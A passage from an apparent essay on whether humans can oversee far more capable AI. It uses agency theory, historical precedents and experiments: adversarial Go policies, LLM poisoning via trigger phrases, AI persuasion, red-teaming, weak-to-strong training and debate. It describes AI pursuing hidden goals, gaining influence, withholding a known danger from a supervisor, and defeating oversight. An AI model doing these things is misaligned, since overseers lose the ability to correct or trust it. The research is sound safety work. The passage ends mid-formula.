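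Some recent work applies this model to AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines the model with the common law of agency to analyse AI systems that act as assistants and co-workers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have terms that describe AI agents secretly pursuing their own goals.

### Why armies obey civilians

An army could overthrow the government that pays it, and about half of open coup attempts succeed. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, asks in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) how a society can have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. He developed his answer in *Armed Servants* (2003), a book that *Agency Theory* reviews.

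Feaver treats civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent. He uses "shirking" to mean pursuing aims other than the civilians', however energetically. Generals shirk, for example, if they exaggerate the cost of a mission they would rather avoid. Civilians can monitor them by limiting what they delegate, offering more autonomy as a reward, choosing officers carefully, listening to journalists and rival services, holding audits and hearings, or taking authority back. They can punish shirking with closer supervision, budget cuts, forced retirement, courts martial, or informal measures that range from a private rebuke to Stalin's mass shootings of officers.

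Most economic models assume that punishment follows automatically once the principal notices disobedience (q = 1). Feaver thinks this is wrong for armies. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two American generals who defied their presidents. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Colin Powell blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but served out his term.

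Even MacArthur's dismissal depended on soldiers accepting it. If he had refused to go, Truman would have needed other soldiers to obey him and remove MacArthur. Feaver concludes that civilians' power to punish rests on "the willingness of the military to be punished". Law and pay give civilians some power over soldiers, but only because the soldiers accept that civilians may use it. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) reviewed thirty years of American experience and again stressed shared norms. He also noted that the main norm strains professional soldiers, since it gives civilians the right to be wrong.

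Monitoring remains necessary even when the norm is strong. In a 2021 article that the US National Defense University sets as course reading, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn note that American officers have never seriously attempted a coup, yet almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has taken office worried that the military had gained too much influence.

Feaver doubts that his theory fits countries where soldiers don't accept civilian rule. *Agency Theory* replies that other states can punish the soldiers instead. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community sent troops to Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. The African Union also acted against Mauritania after a coup in 2005, but that didn't reverse the coup. Like Bowkis's citizens, the weaker party needs a strong ally willing to act.

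Without such a norm, high pay did little to keep the Praetorian Guard loyal. The emperor Augustus created the Guard to protect himself, and as a precaution he gave it two commanders and kept most of its soldiers outside Rome. Under his successor, a single commander, Sejanus, brought them together in one camp at the edge of the city. In AD 41 officers of the Guard killed the emperor Caligula. The guardsmen put his uncle Claudius on the throne, and Claudius paid each of them a large bonus. In 193 they killed another emperor, Pertinax, and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The guardsmen had a reason to replace emperors, because each new one meant another bonus. Later that year Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a frontier army, dismissed the whole Guard and filled it with his own soldiers. Their successors killed several more emperors.

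### Central banks and company boards

A legislature is weaker than central bankers only in skill and information, since the bankers have no army. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains how legislators hold them to account. The bank publishes its minutes, its leaders have to testify, and politicians can replace them through the appointments process. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether inflation is on target. Ashby's law doesn't rule out this kind of oversight, because legislators don't try to control every decision.

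Politicians also deliberately limit their own control over central banks, because they are tempted to stimulate the economy now and let inflation rise later. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Donald Trump tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the president needs a clear cause, and let her stay while she fights the case (AP, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026).

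On the same day, the court allowed presidents to fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. *Takeaways from the Supreme Court’s decisions expanding Trump’s firing power* (Fritze and Cole, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that subordinates remain accountable to the president only if he can remove them. The two rulings reflect a conflict. A principal who can't dismiss an expert may lose control of her, but an expert who fears dismissal may tell the principal what he wants to hear.

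Choosing the expert doesn't guarantee obedience either. Trump demanded lower interest rates and appointed Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve, which raised rates in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that he opened a new inquiry into Fed governor Lisa Cook the following month. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that her lawyer said she had no legal obligation to attend the inquiry's hearing. Both sides rely on the law, and so far neither has ignored a court.

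Company directors usually know less about the business than the chief executive does, but they set the executive's pay, hire auditors and can appoint a replacement. In December 2024 Intel's board forced out its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, and the company carried on without him.

OpenAI's board tried the same thing in November 2023 and failed. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and it had clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale. The board named two interim chief executives within three days, but on the fifth day it agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four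 directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The directors could replace one man, but not the staff who would have gone with him or the investor who supplied the computers. Someone with legal authority to switch off an AI system could face the same problem if hospitals, banks and her own employees relied on it.

### Do smarter agents cause bigger problems?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control to AI. In his scenario, AI systems would get very good at pursuing what people can easily measure, such as profits or few complaints, and the results would drift away from what people want. Systems that sought influence would gain more and more of it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the scenario didn't fit what economists know about agents.

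In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) expects the losses from imperfect agents to grow roughly in proportion to what the agents do. An owner whose AI system does twice as much for her may lose twice as much to its separate aims, but she still ends up better off. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy, when nobody else could do the job, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, and the losses are still modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing people to manage his kingdom. It is far from obvious that he would do worse with more capable managers, and Hanson thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

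Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too*. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong's other example is less apt, because the Guangxu Emperor of China was 27 when his former regent, the Empress Dowager Cixi, put him under house arrest. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, where courts or rivals punish the worst abuses. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that can also restrain AI systems.

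A commenter pointed out that Armstrong chose rulers who had lost their thrones. To show that a gap in understanding increases the danger, he would need evidence that children lose their thrones more often than adults do, and nobody in the discussion had the figures. Some regents do hand over power. Louis XV became king of France at five, with Philippe d'Orléans, the next in line, as regent. Philippe gave up the regency when Louis came of age in 1723. One likely reason is that he had powerful rivals, including the king of Spain, who might have contested the succession if Louis had died. Other adults were watching Philippe, although the boy could not have judged his loyalty himself.

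Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, examined how far economists' principal-agent models apply to AI. In these models, the principal and the agent are usually both perfectly rational. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models also assume that courts enforce contracts, and small changes in assumptions can change their results a great deal.

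Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. A model that lists this option in advance can't show how likely people are to overlook it.

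Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. The danger is what AI systems might later do with the influence they have gained. Similarly, a servant can save his wages, buy a gun and shoot his master without earning an unusual rent.

Hanson objected to their account of his view. He had claimed only that the burden of proof lies with the other side. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, and argued that if this made the models useless, economists would have had good reason to fix them. This is a fair defence of the models for ordinary workplaces. But economists have hardly studied agents much smarter than their principals, so their failure to find a special problem with such agents is weak evidence that there isn't one.

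Hanson's list of difficulties supports a mixed forecast for AI. Companies can easily copy a model, so each copy is easy to replace, and competition between copies may keep their rents low. But copies of one model might coordinate easily, and people may struggle to see what the copies are doing.

A less informed principal can go wrong even when the agent wants exactly what she wants. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, this is worth 430 points on average. If a bracket is broken, it is worth −840. The manager can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, so she expects a gain of

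0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

She would therefore approve the plan, and would intervene only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above about 34%. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. It could ask her to review the plan, which would lose them 100 points, but it expects her to approve anyway. So it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. They can avoid this if the robot asks only when it knows of a danger and the manager knows that it does this. She then stops the robot whenever it asks, and they lose 100 points instead of 840. But a robot with different aims could choose not to ask.

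### Rost's six requirements

Tony Rost considers a more extreme arrangement, in which an AI system governs and people keep the power to override it. He assumes the system is far more capable than any human institution and at least tries to do its job. Its authority covers a limited area, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty, and people must renew its mandate regularly. He tests this arrangement against six requirements drawn mostly from work on existing institutions.

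| Requirement | Existing example | Problem with a far more capable AI | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can follow the reasons for decisions | A secret risk score that Wisconsin judges may consider in sentencing | People might not follow its reasoning even with full access to it | Structural; needs new theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face penalties | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Depends on technical progress |
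| Corrigibility: people can correct or stop it | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | It has to accept limits that it could escape | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination: people can contest its power | The European Commission | It could interfere at will, even if it never does | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it leaves alone what lower levels can handle | National parliaments' right to object to European Union proposals | Its success is always a reason to give it more work | Structural; better design may help |
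| Resilience: the wider system survives its failure | Financial regulation since 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design may help |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would remain however people built the system. Four of the six requirements fail in this way. He thinks that courts could enforce limits on what the system may decide, and that several AI systems could check one another. He thinks political theorists need new ideas about legitimacy and non-domination, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable powers of understanding.

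His most useful point for oversight is that in existing institutions, legitimacy, accountability or non-domination can be weak while the other two stay strong. A central bank may explain itself badly, for example, but legislators can still question and replace its leaders. With a far more capable AI, all three would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the AI does. Suppose three checks each miss one abuse in ten. If they fail independently, one abuse in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all fail for the same reason, one in ten does, and adding a fourth check with the same flaw wouldn't help.

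Critics might say that a test built on democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a superintelligence. Rost replies that the same test gives varied results for existing institutions, and that the failures reveal an unstated assumption in the theories. This is a good but partial answer, because he calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes the failure of those checks true almost by definition. He identifies which checks share this weakness, but not how large the gap in capability must be before they fail.

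### Similar abilities and mutual dependence

All these precedents involve humans of similar ability who depend on one another. This is a valid objection to them, but similar ability and mutual dependence matter for different reasons.

A child king is much less capable than his regent, and most legislators know much less about monetary policy than a central banker. The regent and the central banker can still serve them well if someone on the weaker party's side understands the agent's work, such as a rival noble or a staff economist. An overseer therefore doesn't have to match the agent if she can rely on somebody who does. With a superintelligence, that helper would probably have to be another AI system, and the overseer would need a reason to trust it.

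Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to obey. Soldiers need food, pay and somewhere to live after they retire. Rost describes how Cincinnatus became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. His community expected him to step down and could have punished him if he refused. Julius Caesar, whose army was loyal to him personally, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

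An AI system needs electricity and computer chips, though it has no family or pension. Carlier and Davidson suggest that economic models could treat computing power as an AI system's wages. People could then reward or punish the system by changing how much computing power it gets, if it wanted more and couldn't get it elsewhere. They would lose some of this control if AI systems came to run the power stations and chip factories, and they would also depend more on those systems. OpenAI's directors lost their authority within a week because the company depended on its staff more than the staff depended on the directors.

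### States and companies

The best reply to the objection about similar ability is Bowkis's point that people already steer states and companies more capable than any individual. For example, the regulators who approve a modern airliner know less about it than its manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing could not return it to service in the United States for 20 months. An individual can sometimes resist a state as well. Cook kept her job against the president's wishes because a court protected her and the government complied.

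These cases are evidence that people can control things they don't fully understand. Regulators didn't need to match the expertise of Boeing's engineers to ground the aircraft, because anyone could see that it had crashed. But these cases are successes, and many millions of people have lived under states that they could neither correct nor remove.

A company like Boeing can do far more than any one engineer, but a person does each part of the work and can explain it to an investigator. After the two 737 MAX crashes, investigators read employees' messages and learned what some of them had known. A superintelligence, by contrast, might exceed people at each step of its reasoning as well as overall. Companies also act slowly enough for outsiders to intervene, though not always in time. The second crash came less than five months after the first, while regulators were still letting the aircraft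 fly.

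## Experiments with weaker attackers

In a laboratory, researchers can rate both sides in advance, repeat the contest thousands of times and count every loss, whereas historians can rarely measure how much stronger one side was and often have few records of failed attempts. In one of the clearest experiments, a program that is bad at the board game Go beat one that plays it better than any human.

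### A poor player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that David Wu released in 2019, became very strong at Go by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained an opponent, or "adversary", solely to beat KataGo.

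The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The team could look up the frozen network's move in any position, but they didn't use its weights. The adversary began with random moves and would have lost every game to the full program, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and brought in stronger ones as it improved.

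The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the team barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The team then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

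The second adversary also beat the original KataGo, even when KataGo looked a long way ahead:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Looking further ahead clearly helped, but not enough to be a practical defence.

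The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. It was weaker than KataGo in general Go ability and in resources, since its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. But it was far better at the one kind of position that decided their games, so it did not win while being worse at everything that mattered.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

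Ordinary play gives a very different result. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two free stones. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones, and Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two. The two contests used different versions and settings, so the comparison is inexact.

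KataGo's strength gave so little protection because the program acquired it by playing itself. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the project, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups rarely arise in self-play, so the program has too few examples to learn from. These positions also vary enormously, for example in the size of the ring and the state of the group inside, and lessons from ordinary fights don't carry over well enough. More practice at normal Go therefore improved KataGo's normal play without fixing this weakness.

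Of the four outcomes, the adversary achieved redirection. Within each game, it got KataGo to make particular moves that helped the adversary, but it gained no control over how KataGo played against other opponents.

### Three defences and what followed

From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The adversary's win rate fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

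Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

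| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

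Most of these adversaries used some version of the ring. The one that won 91% of its games used a new tactic. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing in time. The transformer result suggests that the weakness comes from self-play training, or from neural networks more generally, rather than from KataGo's particular design.

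The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. After the nine rounds, the final program reliably beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against an attacker who can adapt.

The outcome therefore depends a lot on who moves last. In the experiments above, the defender's training stopped and a new adversary then looked for remaining weaknesses. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A defender that could find attacks with much less computing power could train against many more of them before releasing the program. But that training would have to cover nearly every variant of the ring, while an attacker needs only one that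 works, as in the weakest-link calculation.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists all three defences as beaten. Tseng and colleagues hoped that training a program against a varied population of opponents might work better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of such methods in another two-player game. These methods generally produced programs that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every program more than half the time.

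KataGo itself gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports improvements in ordinary strength, including fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The transformer that Tseng's team built had the same weakness as its predecessors, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone.

### Corrupted training documents

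Wang's team found a flaw in a finished program, but an attacker may also be able to plant one while a program is still learning. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text.

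Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Into the training text they mixed different numbers of corrupted documents, intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

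The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attack that needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier experiments, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

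Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference to the attack.

The attacker in this experiment has far fewer resources than the developer and needs very little general capability. The model's own capability doesn't protect it, because the attack happens while the model is still acquiring that capability. The result is a limited form of disabling, in which the model stops being useful when the phrase appears but the attacker gains no use of it. In a smaller test, corrupted documents made a model switch from English to German, which counts as redirection because the attacker chose what the model would do. Neither test gave the attacker anything close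 to lasting control.

Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Souly's team didn't test whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents, or whether the gibberish response would survive the later training that companies use to make models helpful and safe. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, and smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

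The order of moves is better for the defender here than in Go, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the documents and the finished model before anyone uses it. But the corrupted documents are hard to find. If every document in the largest training set were as long as these, the developer would be looking for 250 among about 155 million.

### Influence through conversation

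An AI system with no money or weapons could also try to get people to act for it. Cortés and Clive both relied on persuading people who had soldiers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released June 2026) gives the best experimental evidence so far on how persuasive AI systems are compared with skilled humans. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

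In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Most of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The AI systems still changed participants' ratings more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
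|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points, but when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it tied with them.

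The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

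The AI got people to give up some of their money, although it had none to offer them and no authority over them. However, it was the stronger party in the conversation, and it didn't have to find its own audience because the researchers paid participants to talk to it. The most anyone could lose was a pound they had only just received, and it went to a well-known charity. An AI system asking for a large sum, or for access to a company's computers, would probably meet more resistance.

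The format may also have favoured the AI, because canvassers who are used to talking to people face to face could use only text.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The conversations therefore redirected one donation for some people but brought nobody under lasting control. However, a single conversation is a weak test of lasting influence, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

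### Specialists and generalists

The Go experiments suggest that a large advantage in ability gives little protection, but research on language models suggests the opposite. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to get others to break their safety rules in more than 600 pairings. The attackers succeeded far less often once the target exceeded them in general capability. A successful attempt was a redirection, since the target gave one answer it should have refused.

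The two results are compatible because the attackers were of different kinds. Wang's adversary was a specialist that trained only against one unchanging program, until it found a flaw that remained despite the program's ordinary strength. The attacking language models were generalists that relied on broad abilities the stronger targets also had, and they hadn't spent months training against each target. A specialist may not lose ground as the gap in ability widens, as a generalist does.

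Wang and colleagues also found that the specialist's skill was narrow. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo almost every time won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It also did badly against a much earlier version of KataGo. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the trick, also beat Leela Zero. Some general understanding may therefore help an attacker exploit a known flaw in a new target, even if it isn't enough to find the flaw. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

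A specialist needs a target with a flaw, enough practice to find it, and no changes to the target before the attack. An AI system with modest general capability could meet these conditions against widely used software, because it can practise on its own copy. This would be much harder against a government, because the system can't practise repeatedly on the same crisis with the government unchanged. Persuasion falls in between. People differ, but a chatbot's developer can test messages on very many of them and keep whatever works.

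People overseeing an AI system they built are well placed to specialize in finding its flaws, even if it is far more capable than they are, because they can freeze a copy and search it for as long as they like. What they learn may stop being true once the system changes, as the first adversary's trick stopped working when KataGo could no longer pass early. Knowing how to make a system fail in one situation also doesn't let them control what it does in all the others.

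## Experiments with weaker supervisors

A supervisor has to improve what a system does on many tasks, including some that she can't do well herself, whereas an attacker may need only one flaw. Nobody can yet test such supervision on a system far more capable than people, so researchers set up smaller versions of the problem. In some experiments, a weak AI model supervises a strong one. In others, researchers hide information from a judge, who has to rely on better-informed AI systems. Because the researchers know the right answers and the supervisor doesn't, they can measure how much the supervision helped. The aim of this field, called scalable oversight, is to let a less capable overseer judge the work of a more capable system.

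### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, by reinforcing the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety. To study the problem, the team, at OpenAI, put a small model in the human's place:

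1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task.
2. They had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on its answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Let W be the small model's accuracy, S the accuracy of the large model that learned from it, and C the accuracy of the large model that learned from correct answers. The share of the performance gap recovered is

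(S − W) / (C − W).

If W is 60%, S is 70% and C is 80%, the large model has recovered half the gap between W and C. A large model that copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the supervisor only has to bring out knowledge the large model already has, and even unreliable answers may be enough to do that. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

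The results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the large models recovered almost none of the gap when they learned from the weakest supervisors. They usually recovered only about 10% of it when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. This task was the closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

The large models also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a model was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language tasks, but a real supervisor couldn't identify that moment without the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, tracing the main limits to the weak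 model's quality and to excessive training on its answers.

Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. As a form of oversight, this method is dangerous because it lets the stronger model overrule the weaker one, which helps only if the stronger model is right. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to measure one dangerous kind of failure, in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is uncertain.

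### Newer methods

In the original experiments, the test questions resembled the training questions. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the two sets differ in kind, the strong model often performs worse than its supervisors. This is a serious weakness, because people overseeing a more capable system would keep meeting new kinds of work. They had more success with a method that uses several weak supervisors at once and learns how much weight to give each one.

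Another approach is to throw away the supervisor's bad answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a program that uses the weak model's internal activity to predict which of that model's answers are correct. Strong models trained only on the answers it selected did nearly as well as models trained on correct answers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the whole problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

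This is much better than the 10% in 2023, but it may not carry over to large models. When Wen's team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The agents could also check their test score as often as they liked, so they had many opportunities to fit their methods to that test. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code.

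### Judging a debate

In a debate, the supervisor gets help from a second strong system that has a reason to point out the first one's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with both language models and people as judges. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only their arguments over three rounds, including quotations that software had checked against the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

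| Help available to the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | 89% (from earlier research) |

Human judges were almost as accurate with a debate as when they read the story. Khan and colleagues also tested how making the AI systems more persuasive affected model judges. The judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. This is encouraging because AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people in text.

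However, these judges lacked only information. The model judges were about as capable as the debaters, and people who haven't read a story can still follow an argument about it. Someone judging a superintelligence might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested judges that really were less capable. In three of its nine tasks, the judge again couldn't see an article that the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model.

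Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. When judges were missing an article, debate also helped them do better than answering alone, but no better than reading the article themselves. When judges had the same information as the debaters and were only less capable, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. This result is disappointing for oversight, because people supervising a superintelligence would face a gap in capability. Debate's advantage over the single adviser is also less impressive than it sounds, because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

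Kenton and colleagues then let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was just as convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a system on such verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. When a second debater argued for the other answer, the judge did slightly worse than with a lone adviser if the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better if it had chosen wrongly.

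Neither experiment tested debate as a way of training AI systems, which is its main intended use. The proofs about debate apply only to systems trained to debate until they can't improve further. Kenton and colleagues suspect their judges did badly because developers train models to answer questions much more than to assess other models' arguments.

### A rating for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight depends on the size of the capability gap. They had up to 14 language models play oversight games against one another, with each model taking a turn on both sides. Each model then got one rating as an overseer and another as the system that tries to defeat oversight. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

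1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)).

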